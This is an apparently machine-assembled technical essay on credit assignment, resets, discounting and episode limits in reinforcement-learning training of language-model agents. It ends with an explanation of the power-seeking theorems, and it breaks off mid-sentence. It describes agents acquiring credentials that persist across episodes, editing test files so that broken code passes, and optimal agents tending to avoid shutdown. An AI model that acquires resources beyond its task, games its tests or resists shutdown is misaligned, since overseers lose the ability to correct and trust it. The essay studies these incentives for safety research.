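Suppose C and D are the two full attempts, and only one of the six branches succeeds, which starts from C just before turn 6. The fix in turn 4 gets +1 through that branch and −0.38 through the original attempt, so training now makes the fix more likely. But if the agent had wasted turn 3 of C rereading a file, that turn would have received the same credit.

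### Replaying a conversation

When agents act only by writing text to one another, the transcript can serve as the saved state. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses this in a method called C3, which cuts the transcript just before one message, replaces that message, and lets the remaining agents finish. The resulting credit is exact apart from sampling noise if the transcript contains everything that affects what follows, or if the system redraws any random part. This guarantee no longer holds if the result depends on a website or file that the transcript can't restore.

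The test used a two-agent team built on Qwen3-4B, in which one agent plans and the other writes the solution. Ranking alternative messages by four continuations each correlated at 0.69 with a reference ranking from 16 separate continuations. A critic trained on the same attempts reached 0.29. Two reference rankings correlated with each other at 0.73, so four continuations came close to the best measurable agreement.

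*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents CCPO, a method that removes an agent instead of replacing a message. One model, the Thinker, writes notes on a mathematics problem, and another, the Solver, answers it. The Thinker's credit is the team's reward minus the reward when the Solver answers alone. The researchers get the second reward by actually running the Solver alone.

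This credit measures the value of having notes at all. If the Solver succeeds 40% of the time alone and 60% of the time with typical notes, a poor set of notes that gives it a 50% success rate still earns positive credit on average. The offset doesn't depend on what the notes contain, so it adds noise without biasing the update.

CCPO beat a shared reward by 1.0 to 2.2 points on the MATH500 test set with all four models trained by GRPO. Results elsewhere were mixed. For example, Qwen2.5-7B scored 45.0% with CCPO and 57.5% with the shared reward on AMC23, a small competition set.

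HCAPO, which Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) present in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, estimates an action's value without running any alternatives. It uses a 2019 result that relates this value to how much more common the action is among successful attempts than among all attempts. In the earlier example, the agent fixes a bug in turn 5 half the time, and 80% of successful attempts contain the fix. The ratio of 80% to 50% is 1.6, and multiplying it by the overall success rate of 0.5 gives 0.8, which equals the success rate after the fix.

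The difficulty is estimating how likely an action was, given that the attempt succeeded. *GraphHCA* (2026) explains that the original method trained a separate model to do this. HCAPO instead shows the policy model the successful outcome and computes the probability the model then gives to the action it took. It divides this probability by the average over all turns of the attempt, not by the action's probability without the outcome. A routine response can therefore score well because it is predictable, even if it made no difference to the outcome.

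With a 7-billion-parameter model, HCAPO reached 73.8% in WebShop and 91.4% in ALFWorld. Those scores are well above GRPO's but about level with those of GiGPO, which compares actions from states that recur by chance. So the evidence doesn't show that looking back from the outcome works better than comparing attempts at a shared state.

Zhang's survey describes all three methods as relying on a model's prediction about the alternative. This is roughly right for HCAPO, but C3 and CCPO run the alternative and observe the reward.

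### What a reset removes

ROCK, the sandbox manager described in *Let It Flow*, has four basic operations for training environments. *Make* creates an environment, *step* carries out an action and returns the result, *reset* returns the environment to its default state, and *close* releases its computing resources. A separate operation saves a sandbox's current state as a new image, so developers can deliberately carry changes from one attempt over to later ones.

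A training system can't reset a live website. Closing the browser doesn't cancel an order or recall a message, and the site may have changed by the next visit. Zhang also lists experiments that show different versions of a page to different visitors, and services that refuse requests after too much use. The system can restore its own browser but not the server behind the page, which is one reason to train on replicas of websites.

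Resets also change what an agent can gain from acquiring resources. Suppose an agent can spend two turns obtaining a credential that gives it more computing time. This lowers its chance of finishing the current task by 0.02, but having the credential would raise its chance by 0.10 on each of the next ten. If the credential survives the resets, obtaining it raises the expected number of tasks finished by 0.98 over all eleven, but if a reset deletes it after the current task, that number falls by 0.02.

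If training adds up rewards separately for each episode, the action still gets a credit of −0.02, even if the credential survives into the next episode. Leaving out the reset can therefore make the credential useful later without necessarily creating a training signal for obtaining it. Resetting between episodes doesn't change the credit for benefits within an episode. A credential obtained at turn 10 can help at turn 90, and the reward at the end reflects that help.

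### Incentives that cross episodes

Effects can still pass from one episode to another through state outside the sandbox, most obviously through persistent memory. The harness built for ROME, the agent in *Let It Flow*, keeps a to-do file across sessions (continuous periods of use), so a session can end without a reset. Chen and colleagues point out in their survey *The Horizon Gap* that one episode can span several sessions if the system's state persists.

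An agent can also affect later attempts through shared services. ROCK can place several agents in one sandbox, and separate sandboxes might use the same package cache or account. If an agent improves a shared service, later attempts may benefit. GRPO doesn't reward the improvement when every attempt in the group benefits equally, because the group's average reward rises by as much as each attempt's own.

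An agent can also affect the data used to train its successors. The system in *Let It Flow* lets developers refine an agent with feedback from users, whose reactions depend partly on what the agent has done. An agent could then improve its later scores by changing its users instead of serving them better.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested when training leads a learner to exploit such possibilities. They call an incentive *present* if a behaviour would improve performance; *revealed* if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would come to adopt the behaviour more often than by chance; and *pursued* if the learner does adopt it.

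In one test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Cooperating lowers its reward now and raises its reward in the next round. The discount factor is 0, so the objective counts only the current reward and the agent should always defect. Suppose, for example, that the decrease is 1 and the increase is 2. An agent that always cooperates then gets about 1 per round, while one that always defects gets 0.

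*Population-based training* can reveal this incentive. It trains several learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that happen to cooperate earn more reward over the whole interval between replacements, so the training copies them even though each learner's objective ignores the future. Krueger and colleagues found that adding this selection could make learners that had otherwise behaved as intended fail at high rates.

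Q-learning, which estimates an action's value from the rewards that follow it, also failed in some cases without any such selection, probably because it assigned credit to the wrong action. An agent that tends to repeat its last action receives the benefit of earlier cooperation just as it cooperates again, so it can credit the later action instead of the earlier one.

The researchers also simulated a content recommender. Population-based training made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. To prevent this, they tried *context swapping*, which keeps moving each learner to a different copy of the environment so that it can't benefit from its own earlier actions. This worked in the simple tests but not in the recommender simulation.

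Krueger and colleagues built the incentive into all of these environments, so the experiments show that the mechanism can occur but give little evidence of how common it is. It could apply to language-model agents, because developers also select among checkpoints and training settings. If memory or services persist between episodes, selection could favour runs that leave resources for their later episodes, even when the objective covers only one episode at a time. A full reset prevents this, because a run can't then raise its score by leaving resources behind.

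Some training deliberately rewards effects across sessions. *Memory-R2* (Yan, Bahloul and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent to take notes on a long series of conversations. After each part of a session, the agent can add, change or delete entries in its memory. At the end, a separate model answers questions using the final memory. The reward depends on the quality of those answers, minus a penalty if the memory grows too large. Training starts with up to 8 sessions and increases to 16 and then 32. All the sessions form one episode, so a note from the first session can earn reward after the last.

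The method also restores the agent's memory from just before a chosen session, runs that session several times, and compares the resulting memories on questions about that session. Because every run starts from the same memory, the comparison separates the quality of the new notes from the effect of what the agent had stored earlier.

The reward for the final memory isn't always assigned to the responsible action. Yan and colleagues score the final memory separately on the questions about each session and assign each score to that session's actions. If the agent, during session 20, deletes a fact from session 3, the answers about session 3 get worse and the actions in session 3 receive the lower score. The reruns don't correct this, because a rerun of session 20 is scored only on questions about session 20. The objective thus depends on what happens to a note over all 32 sessions, but the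 learning rule largely doesn't account for which later action destroyed it.

This training gives the agent a reason to preserve information for later sessions, but little opportunity to gain anything else. The conversations are fixed recordings, so nothing the agent stores can change what the people in them say later.

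## Length limits, discounting and how far ahead training looks

As in Memory-R2, how far into the future an objective counts rewards can differ from how far back the learning rule credits actions for a reward, and neither has to match the length of the episode.

### Episode length, reward horizon and credit horizon

Suppose an agent works on a bug for 200 turns, and its developers train it with the settings that Turn-PPO used in a simulated shop, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.9$ per turn. The discount factor gives the objective a reward horizon of about 100 turns. Generalized advantage estimation shrinks a surprise by a factor of $\gamma\lambda = 0.891$ for each turn it travels back, so the credit horizon is about 9 turns. Turns further back than that depend on the critic for their credit.

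With GRPO and an undiscounted outcome reward, all three lengths would be 200 turns.

The reward horizon can also be longer than the episode. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated ball to push a cube to one target after another. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, but the discount factor of 0.99 gave a horizon of about 100 steps, and a critic estimated the rewards that would have come after the cut-off. Actions can even get credit for rewards that the objective leaves out. In Krueger and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, the objective counted only the current round, but selection among learners favoured actions that increased reward in the next round.

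### What discounting does to a final reward

The rule of thumb for the reward horizon comes from adding up the weights of a reward of 1 at every future step:

$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

The effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is 100 steps at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 20 steps at $\gamma = 0.95$. Rewards beyond the horizon still count, but less. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away keeps 37% of its value, and one 200 steps away keeps 13%.

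If a step is a token instead of a turn, the same factor removes almost all of a reward more than a turn or two away. Matching a discount of 0.99 per turn with 500-token turns would require a discount of 0.99998 per token.

Most agents get a single reward at the end of an episode. *AdaStep* (2026), a refinement of GiGPO, gives the return from turn $t$ as $\gamma^{T-t}$ times that reward. Discounting multiplies the returns of equally long plans by the same number, so it can change the ranking only when plans differ in length.

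Suppose an agent can submit its fix in 10 turns with an 80% chance of passing, or test it first and submit in 30 turns with a 95% chance. Without discounting, testing is better. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, submitting early is worth 0.72 and testing first is worth 0.70. In general, $n$ extra turns are worthwhile only if they multiply the chance of success by more than $\gamma^{-n}$. For 20 turns, that factor is 1.22 at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 2.79 at $\gamma = 0.95$. So with a single final reward, discounting works as a length penalty. The agent still has an incentive to plan for the end of the episode, because all the reward comes there.

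Discounting also weakens the signal at early turns. At $\gamma = 0.95$, the return at the first turn of a successful 200-turn episode is about 0.004% of the final reward, so training barely changes the agent's choice there unless something rescales the return.

Published agent training uses quite different settings:

| System | Discount factor | Where it applies | Share of a reward left after 50 turns |
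|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1 | whole attempt | 100% |
| Turn-PPO | 0.99 per turn | returns and critic | 61% |
| GiGPO | 0.95 per turn | step advantage only | 8% |
| Kimi-Researcher | between 0 and 1, value not published | successful attempts only | unknown |

The value for GRPO is implicit in its uniform advantage.

GiGPO in effect trains on two objectives. Feng and colleagues leave the return of the whole attempt undiscounted and discount only the returns they compare at a shared state. They give 10 points for a success and subtract 0.1 for an invalid action. In the example above, the undiscounted part favours testing by 1.5 points on average, while the discounted part favours submitting early by about 2.8. If the two parts are weighted equally and the state recurs often enough to compare both choices, the combined objective favours submitting early.

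To encourage shorter searches, Moonshot AI trains Kimi-Researcher with a discount on successful attempts, multiplying the reward by $\gamma$ for each step between an action and the end. It gives the formula but not the value of $\gamma$. An average task took 23 steps, so the first action of a successful attempt would keep 80% of the reward at $\gamma = 0.99$ but only 10% at $\gamma = 0.9$, which would make for very different training objectives. Discounting only successful attempts makes sense if failures score below zero, because discounting a penalty would encourage the agent to delay failure.

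The two published values below 1 come from training models with at most 7 billion parameters on short tasks, so they are weak evidence about the settings used to train the largest commercial agents.

### Less noise or a different goal

Many credit methods estimate the same return in different ways. Baselines, comparisons from a restored state and potential-based shaping all leave the best policy unchanged. If two estimators agree on average for every policy, they share an optimum, and training with the noisier one takes more attempts to reach it. In practice, training clips its updates and stops long before reaching an optimum, so two such methods can still produce agents that behave differently.

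Discounting is different because it changes the return itself. If testing before submitting has a lower discounted return than submitting immediately, more data will only make the agent more likely to skip the test.

A biased critic can shift the result too. Suppose writing a test first leads to success 90% of the time and editing the code directly 70% of the time, but the critic values the two resulting situations at 0.6 and 0.7. Suppose also that its predictions are accurate from the following turn on. With no discounting, the average advantage of writing the test exceeds that of editing directly by

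$$-0.1 + 0.3\lambda$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the difference is +0.2, which is correct. Below $\lambda = 1/3$ it is negative, so training makes the better action less likely. More attempts help only if they also correct the critic.

Rewards for immediate approval change the training goal most explicitly. An overseer scores each turn as it happens, and the learning rule gives that turn no credit for later rewards. Suppose an agent edits a test file in turn 3 so that broken code will pass in turn 6. An outcome reward based on those tests would reinforce the edit, but an overseer who sees no good reason for it can give it a low score immediately. MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) uses a one-step reward horizon to keep later rewards from reinforcing such edits. The agent can still learn to take actions that help later, but only if the overseer foresees their value when scoring them.

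### A true end and an imposed cut-off

Chen and colleagues define an episode as ending in success, failure or a time-out. A time-out can mean that the task has a deadline, or that the trainer stopped the attempt to save computation although the task could have gone on. Pardo and colleagues show that these two cases call for different training.

If the deadline is part of the task, the agent needs to know how much time is left. In one of their examples, a car stuck behind a queue has to advance nine places to reach its exit. Waiting in the queue is safe and advances the car with 50% probability at each step. Overtaking advances it with 80% probability but has a 10% chance of a collision. With plenty of time, the car should wait. With exactly nine steps left, it has to advance at every step, and its chance of reaching the exit is 13% if it always overtakes and 0.2% if it always waits. An agent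 that could observe the time left learned to take more risks as it ran out, which an agent that observes only its position can't do.

A known deadline also removes any incentive to prepare for what follows it. Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop forward for 300 steps. When it received the remaining time as an input, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end, and would have fallen if the simulation had continued. The equivalent for a software agent would be a quick patch that passes the tests but makes the next change harder.

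If the cut-off is only a convenience, the trainer should count the reward that would have followed it. Pardo and colleagues do this by adding the critic's prediction for the last state, $\gamma V(s_T)$, to the return at a cut-off but not at a true end. Trained this way on 200-step episodes, the robot learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. The cube-pushing agent, trained the same way on 50-step episodes, did far better over 1,000 steps than one that treated each cut-off as a true end.

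Language-model agents often fall between the two cases. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) describes a software agent whose training attempts stop at 60 turns or 65,536 tokens of context, while evaluation allows 150 turns and twice the context. The shorter training limit reduces the resources needed to run several attempts per task. An attempt that exceeds either limit counts as truncated, while a submission on the last allowed turn counts as complete. The agent therefore trains under a real deadline, but will face a different one afterwards.

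### What to do with an attempt that ran out

Suppose that in a group of eight attempts, three pass, three submit and fail, and two reach the turn limit. The trainer can treat the last two as failures, leave them out of the update, or estimate how they would have ended. The table shows the advantages under each option, not divided by the standard deviation. For the third option, it assumes the critic's estimate is a 60% chance of passing for each unfinished attempt.

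| Treatment | Passed | Failed | Cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat as failure | +0.625 | −0.375 | −0.375 |
| Leave out | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Estimate the rest | +0.475 | −0.525 | +0.075 |

The same 60 turns of work can count against the agent, not count at all, or count slightly in its favour.

Treating a cut-off as a failure teaches the agent to submit something before the limit, since even a guess has some chance of passing. This saves computation and is appropriate if users will impose the same limit, but it also discourages careful work that is going well but slowly. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents that work with images as well as text, penalizes reaching the cap, idling and looping only in unsuccessful attempts. An agent that takes many turns to get the right answer keeps its full reward unless it repeated searches, which are penalized even in successful attempts.

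Leaving out attempts that run past the limit avoids penalizing good but unfinished work, and Together AI chose this approach for DeepSWE. But it also means that failed submissions are penalized while running out of turns is not. Suppose half of the group's submissions pass, but one attempt has gone badly enough that its code would pass only 20% of the time. Submitting then has an average advantage of −0.3, while running past the limit has an advantage of zero. Training makes submission less likely here, so the agent may learn to run out of turns instead.

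Estimating the reward that an unfinished attempt would have gone on to earn comes closest to scoring it as if there were no length limit, but GRPO has no critic to make the estimate. A system that saves the environment's state could instead resume some of the unfinished attempts. This gives an unbiased estimate, but it uses the computation that the limit was meant to save.

### Length penalties

A penalty for going over budget can lead an agent to give up on a task it might still solve. *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes this side effect in a controller that steers a model's reasoning. Suppose the agent reaches its budget with a 20% chance of still solving the task, the reward for solving it is 1, and the penalty for going over is 0.3. Continuing has an expected reward of 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, while giving up earns 0, so the agent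 gives up. The controller's training therefore penalises both answering after going over budget and stopping with a wrong answer while budget remains. No penalty applies within 10% of the budget.

A hard limit can have a similar effect without any penalty in the reward. In *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026), a model answers several problems in one response with a fixed total number of tokens, and the reward is the share it gets right. If a brief style finishes all five problems and a wordy one only three, and each extra answer has a 60% chance of being right, the brief style raises the expected reward by 2 × 0.6 / 5 = 0.24. Extra reasoning still raises the reward if it improves accuracy enough to outweigh the loss from problems left unanswered. These are reasoning problems with no tools, but an agent's turn limit works the same way if earlier detours leave too few turns for useful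 work near the end.

Length limits that are too tight hurt performance. The *Athena-Brain Technical Report* (2026), on a model for robots, compares caps of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, each combined with a reward for short responses. Responses got shorter under all three caps. The 4,000-token cap clearly reduced performance on complex reasoning, while the 16,000-token cap gave the best performance with only moderately longer responses. The developers went no higher because a very large budget would have made the length reward ineffective.

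The way the loss is averaged can also favour certain lengths. *Long-MDR* averages the loss over the tokens of each attempt and then over attempts, so each token in a 50,000-token attempt gets a fifth of the weight it would get in a 10,000-token attempt. Per token, short successes are therefore reinforced more strongly than long ones, and long failures are discouraged less than short ones. Yin and colleagues' objective gives every token in the group equal weight, so longer attempts count for more in total. Neither rule is part of the reward, so a developer who looked only at the reward would miss these effects.

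### Raising the limit during training

A step limit can end many attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. *DeskCraft* (2026), a benchmark of professional desktop work, gave Kimi K2.6 up to 300 steps per task and recorded when it finished.

| Steps taken | Tasks completed by then |
|---|---|
| 25 | 17.0% |
| 100 | 34.3% |
| 150 | 34.9% |
| 181 | 35.7% |

No attempt that ran past 200 steps succeeded. If these had been training attempts, a limit of 25 steps would have cut off more than half of the successful ones, and a limit of 100 would have cut off about one in 25. An agent that knew it had only 25 steps might have worked faster, so the first figure is probably too high.

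This suggests starting with a short limit and raising it. Short attempts use little compute, and a weak agent often wanders in its later turns. As the agent improves and takes on harder tasks, more of the attempts that reach the limit are worth continuing. KLong's developers raised their time limits in stages, and Golubev and colleagues doubled their turn limit, with mixed results. *Long-MDR* also changes the horizon on a schedule.

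A curriculum of this kind can affect the policy the agent ends up with, even though it doesn't change the final objective, which is the one used in the last stage. An agent might learn under a 40-turn limit never to run the full test suite. Raising the limit makes testing worthwhile, but the agent will discover this only if it still sometimes tries it. The clearest evidence that longer limits help comes from giving more turns to agents that already use them well.

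### Summarising to get past the context window

The context window, the amount of text a model can read at once, also limits episode length. Moonshot AI reports that a research agent with no memory management can fill its window within 10 iterations. Its Kimi-Researcher agent could keep important information and drop unneeded documents, which extended an attempt to more than 50 iterations. In an early comparison, a model trained with this mechanism used 30% more iterations and performed better than one trained without it.

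Dropping text by a fixed rule doesn't require any learning. If the model writes a summary instead, training can treat the summary as one of the agent's actions. In *CompactionRL* (2026), it works like this:

1. When the space left in the window falls below a threshold, the harness asks the model to summarise what it needs to continue.
2. The harness rebuilds the context from the summary and the most recent turns, and the agent carries on.
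3. At the end, the trainer applies the attempt's reward to every segment, including the summaries.

A summary that preserves the right error message can therefore get credit for a success that comes long after the original message has left the context. The credit horizon covers the whole attempt, even though the model's context never holds all of it at once. As with ordinary GRPO, a bad summary in a successful attempt gets the same credit as a good one. *RECAP* (2026) instead gives each summary its own reward, which is higher when the summary introduces less distortion. It estimates that distortion from one sampled continuation.

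*Beyond the Context Window* (Lu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents SUPO, a method that trains tool use and summarising together. Several later systems use it as a baseline. On CodeGym, a set of tasks that require many function calls, ordinary GRPO with a 32,000-token window raised success from 32.0% to 44.5%. SUPO reached 45.3% with a window of only 4,000 tokens, which the agent could fill eight times. On BrowseComp-Plus, SUPO scored 14 points higher than GRPO, according to the first version of the paper, *Scaling LLM Multi-Turn RL with End-to-End Summarization-Based Context Management* (2025).

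One detail of SUPO that matters for credit is how it computes the group average when each attempt has become several training sequences. Suppose a success with reward 1 has eight segments and a failure with reward 0 has two. Averaged over attempts, the reward is 0.5, so each segment of the success gets +0.5. Averaged over sequences, it is 0.8, so each gets only +0.2, and long successes lose much of their credit. Lu and colleagues average over attempts. Switching to sequences lowered the CodeGym score to 42.1%, below GRPO's.

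SUPO also leaves out attempts that reach the limit on steps or summaries without an answer. Without this exclusion, according to Lu and colleagues, the habit of summarising can collapse. This is probably because attempts with many summaries are long and reach a limit most often, so penalising cut-offs also penalises summarising. However, the 45.3% on CodeGym came from a version without the exclusion, so the collapse doesn't happen everywhere.

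A model without such training can do much worse when it summarises its history, because it can forget what it has tried and try it again. *DeLoop* (2026) compares Qwen3-8B on 300 CodeGym tasks with its full history and with a summary every 4,096 tokens. With summaries, the share of attempts in which the agent got stuck repeating itself rose from 29.0% to 57.3%, and success fell from 31.7% to 25.1%. Five other summary formats, including one that included warnings about earlier actions, made little difference, with success between 24.0% and 27.0%.

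Summarising worked better on search tasks. In *ReSum* (2025), it improved search agents by 4.5 points on average without training, and by up to a further 8.2 points with reinforcement learning. This may be because a long search can outgrow the context window, whereas the CodeGym attempts averaged about 24,000 tokens with their full history, so summaries mostly removed text that the model could have kept.

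Summarizing or rebuilding the context makes much longer episodes possible. *ECHO* (2026) lets an agent with a 32,000-token window rebuild its context up to five times, for a total of 192,000 tokens. It keeps the latest three turns and up to eight earlier ones that the model selects, instead of a free-form summary. *ContextPilot* (2026) tested SUPO on search with a limit of 100 steps and a summary triggered at 28,500 tokens. The training software may still impose a limit. *WebCoder* (2026), which trains agents to build websites, drops the oldest tokens from any training sequence longer than 65,536 tokens, so the update can compute a response's probability from less text than the agent saw when it wrote the response.

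Lu and colleagues found that on complex searches, allowing an agent more rounds of summarising after training than during it improved results further. An agent can therefore work productively for longer than any episode it trained on, even though no reward in training came from that far ahead.

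## What the power-seeking theorems assume and prove

How far ahead an objective counts rewards matters a great deal for the power-seeking theorems. Turner, Smith and colleagues proved early versions of the best-known ones for farsighted agents in *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (2019), which they revised in 2021 as *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. Some results in the revised version hold at every discount factor, but the ones about avoiding shutdown assume an agent that doesn't discount future rewards at all.

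The theorems are about *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different goals have reason to take the same intermediate steps. For example, someone who wants to get quickly to a random place on Earth will probably start by driving to an airport. Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell had argued that staying switched on and gathering resources are such steps for an AI system. Sceptics answered that machines have no instinct to dominate because they never evolved. Turner and colleagues proved results about this question for one precisely defined kind of agent.

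### The setting and the measure

The environment has a finite number of states and actions, and the agent always knows which state it is in. Rewards depend only on the state. The agent follows an optimal policy, one that gets the highest possible return for its reward function. The process never stops, so the model represents shutdown as a *terminal state*, which the agent can't leave and whose reward it collects forever.

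In the paper's running example, the agent starts with three actions (the state names here are simplified):

- Shutting down leads to a terminal state.
- Going left leads through an entrance to a room with two states. The agent can stay in L1, but from L2 it has to go straight back to L1.
- Going right leads through an entrance to a room with states R1 and R2. The agent can stay in either or move between them.

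Neither room has a way back to the start.

Turner and colleagues take power to be the ability to achieve goals in general. Their measure, POWER, averages the best achievable return over a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of reward functions:

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the return of an optimal policy for reward function $R$, starting from state $s$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent cannot control its starting state. The factor in front turns a discounted sum into an average per step, so POWER stays finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1. At $\gamma = 0$ and $\gamma = 1$, POWER is defined as the limit of the formula.

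Suppose every state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1.

| State | What the agent can do from there | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | nothing | 1/2 |
| R1 | stay, or move to R2 and stay | 2/3 |
| L1 | stay, or alternate with L2 | (2/3 + γ/2) / (1 + γ) |

One uniform reward averages 1/2, and the larger of two averages 2/3. From R1, the agent can settle in whichever state has the higher reward, for an average of 2/3. From L1, it can do so only if L1 has the higher reward, which happens half the time. Otherwise its best option is to alternate, starting with L2. The larger reward then has weight 1 and the smaller reward, which averages 1/3, has weight $\gamma$, for an average of $(2/3 + \gamma/3)/(1+\gamma)$. The mean of the two cases for L1 is the formula in the table. It gives 0.61 at $\gamma = 0.5$ and 0.58 at $\gamma = 1$, because a more farsighted agent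 loses more from the forced returns to L1.

A higher discount factor can also change which of two states has more POWER. In an example from the 2019 version, one state leads immediately to a choice of two places to stay, and another leads to a choice of three after a one-step wait. The first state's POWER is 2/3 at every discount factor. The second state's POWER is $\tfrac12(1-\gamma) + \tfrac34\gamma$, which is larger only if $\gamma$ exceeds 2/3.

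### Counting reward functions by permuting them

Turner and colleagues need a way to count reward functions to say what "most" of them favour. They take any reward function and rearrange its rewards among the states in every possible way. They call the resulting set of reward functions the original function's *orbit*.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate this with a simplified Pac-Man who can die at once, or survive and end up with either a cherry or an apple. If the values 10, 5 and 0 are assigned to these three outcomes, death has the highest value in two of the six possible orders, and survival is best in the other four. The same is true of any three different values.

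In the 2021 paper, one option beats another for most reward functions if, in every orbit (the set of all permutations of a given reward function), it wins under at least as many permutations as it loses. The paper applies the same count to distributions over reward functions. This is a weak sense of "most" because a tie is enough, but the condition must hold whatever reward function we start from.

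The count also weights every permutation equally. Turner and colleagues point out that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so some permutations are more likely than others in practice.

### Where farsightedness enters

Two of the results hold at every discount factor from 0 to 1. They compare *visit distributions*, which record how often a policy visits each state, with later visits discounted. By Proposition 6.6, if the distributions available from one state contain a relabelled copy of those that matter from another, the first state has at least as much POWER for most reward distributions. Proposition 6.9 extends this to actions. If action $a$ makes available a copy of everything that action $a'$ makes available, and the agent can reach the states involved only by choosing one of these two actions now, $a$ is optimal at least as often as $a'$.

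In the example, we can swap the two entrances with each other, L1 with R1, and L2 with R2. Everything the agent can do on the left then has a counterpart on the right, where the agent can also stay in R2. So for most reward functions, going right is at least as good as going left, however short-sighted the agent is.

The match is hard to satisfy because it has to hold at every step. It fails for shutdown in this example because an agent that shuts down receives the same state's reward from the first step on, while an agent that enters a room first has to pass through the entrance. Suppose seven of the eight states have a reward of 1 and the eighth has 0. At any discount factor strictly between 0 and 1, shutting down is better than going left under two permutations of these rewards, those with the 0 at the left entrance or at L1, and worse under one, with the 0 at the shutdown state.

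Theorem 6.13 avoids this by considering *average-optimal* policies, which maximise long-run average reward, the limiting case of $\gamma = 1$. The reward from a single step through an entrance doesn't affect that average. In the same orbit, shutdown and going left now tie at one permutation each, and going right beats shutdown by one permutation to zero.

The theorem compares sets of long-run behaviours, such as staying in one state or cycling between two. If one set contains a relabelled copy of another, and no behaviour outside the two sets visits any of their states, average-optimal policies end up in the first set at least as often as in the second.

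Corollary 6.14 applies this to any single state in which the agent could stay forever. If the agent can reach at least one other such state, then for most reward functions it is at least as likely to end up elsewhere as to stay in the first. It may still pass through a state it tends not to stay in, as a robot might cross the middle of a room without idling there. But an agent can't leave a terminal state, such as shutdown, so tending not to stay in one means tending not to enter it. Turner and colleagues conclude that average-optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown.

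The size of the effect depends on the number of alternatives to shutdown. The 2019 version includes a grid with 11 states, and the agent can stay in any of them. If the rewards are independent draws from the same distribution, each state is equally likely to be the best. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, 10/11 of reward functions therefore have optimal policies that avoid whichever state stands for shutdown.

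Less is settled for $\gamma$ just below 1. Because POWER is continuous in $\gamma$, an action that strictly gains POWER at $\gamma = 1$ also does so at discount factors close enough to 1. The paper leaves the corresponding question about optimal actions to future work, and only conjectures that optimal agents with $\gamma$ near 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

The discount factor $\gamma$ above which optimal policies stop changing depends on the reward function, and no value below 1 works for all reward functions. Suppose an agent can either receive a reward of 0.99 per step forever, starting now, or receive nothing for one step and then 1 per step forever. It should wait only if $\gamma$ is above 0.99, and bringing the two rewards closer together moves this threshold closer to 1.

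An optimal agent doesn't always head for the state with the most POWER. *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* (Turner, writing as TurnTrout, 2019) corrects an early reading of the theorems on this point. For example, college might lead to two careers and trade school to a third, with trade-school graduates still able to go to college. Trade school then has more POWER because it keeps all three careers open. But if each career is equally likely to be the best, two thirds of agents should go straight to college.

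In a comment on the same post, Turner distinguishes the discount factor from the number of steps an agent can plan ahead. The theorems take the optimal policy as given, so they treat a farsighted agent as one that cares about distant rewards and assume it can work out how to get them.

### From optimal agents to retargetable ones

Turner and Tadepalli dropped the assumption that the agent is optimal. Their proof depends on whether changing a parameter, such as the reward function, can redirect the agent from one set of outcomes to another. A decision procedure is *$n$-retargetable* from set A to set B if every parameter setting that leads to A has $n$ permutations that lead to B, with no overlap between the permutations of different settings. For such procedures, Turner and Tadepalli prove (Theorem 3.6) that in each orbit, at least $n$ times as many settings favour B as favour A.

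Pac-Man's choice is 2-retargetable from death to survival because we can swap death's value with the cherry's or the apple's. An agent that picks one of the three outcomes at random also satisfies the definition, since it survives two times in three under every parameter setting. An agent that always chooses death does not, because changing the parameters never changes its choice.

Their larger example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple. The reward depends only on what is on the screen at step 1,000. Far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, because the player can collect different items and reach other rooms. Let $n$ be the number of possible screens outside the room divided by the number inside it, rounded down. Among the permutations of the reward across screens, at least $n$ times as many make a reward-maximising planner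 leave the room as make it stay. The result needs no discount factor, because the objective counts only the reward at step 1,000.

For trained agents, the argument depends on what training can find. DQN, a 2015 learning algorithm, never gets out of the first room, so no reward function can retarget it to outcomes elsewhere. Turner and Tadepalli then consider an algorithm that can explore three more rooms and gets a positive reward for each item it holds at the end. If it stays in the first room for the key, swapping the rewards for the key and the sword makes it leave to get the sword. They speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, and therefore more likely to produce agents that seek power.

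They also list cases where the result doesn't apply or needn't cause concern. The agent's goals may match those of the people it works for. The procedure may not be retargetable, or may be retargetable only over actions. For example, a reward for pressing a particular button can change which button the agent presses without giving it a reason to care about the consequences.

### Goals about whole histories

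Turner also analyzes goals that can depend on everything the agent observes over a fixed number of steps. Suppose an agent sees four black-and-white pixels and flips one of them at each of ten steps. If it flips pixel 1 first, it "dies" and its later actions have no effect, so only one history is possible. If it flips pixel 2 first, it can still bring about $4^9 = 262{,}144$ histories. For any goal, staying alive is at least as good as dying under at least 262,144 out of every 262,145 permutations of that goal.

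This bias depends on what the goal is about:

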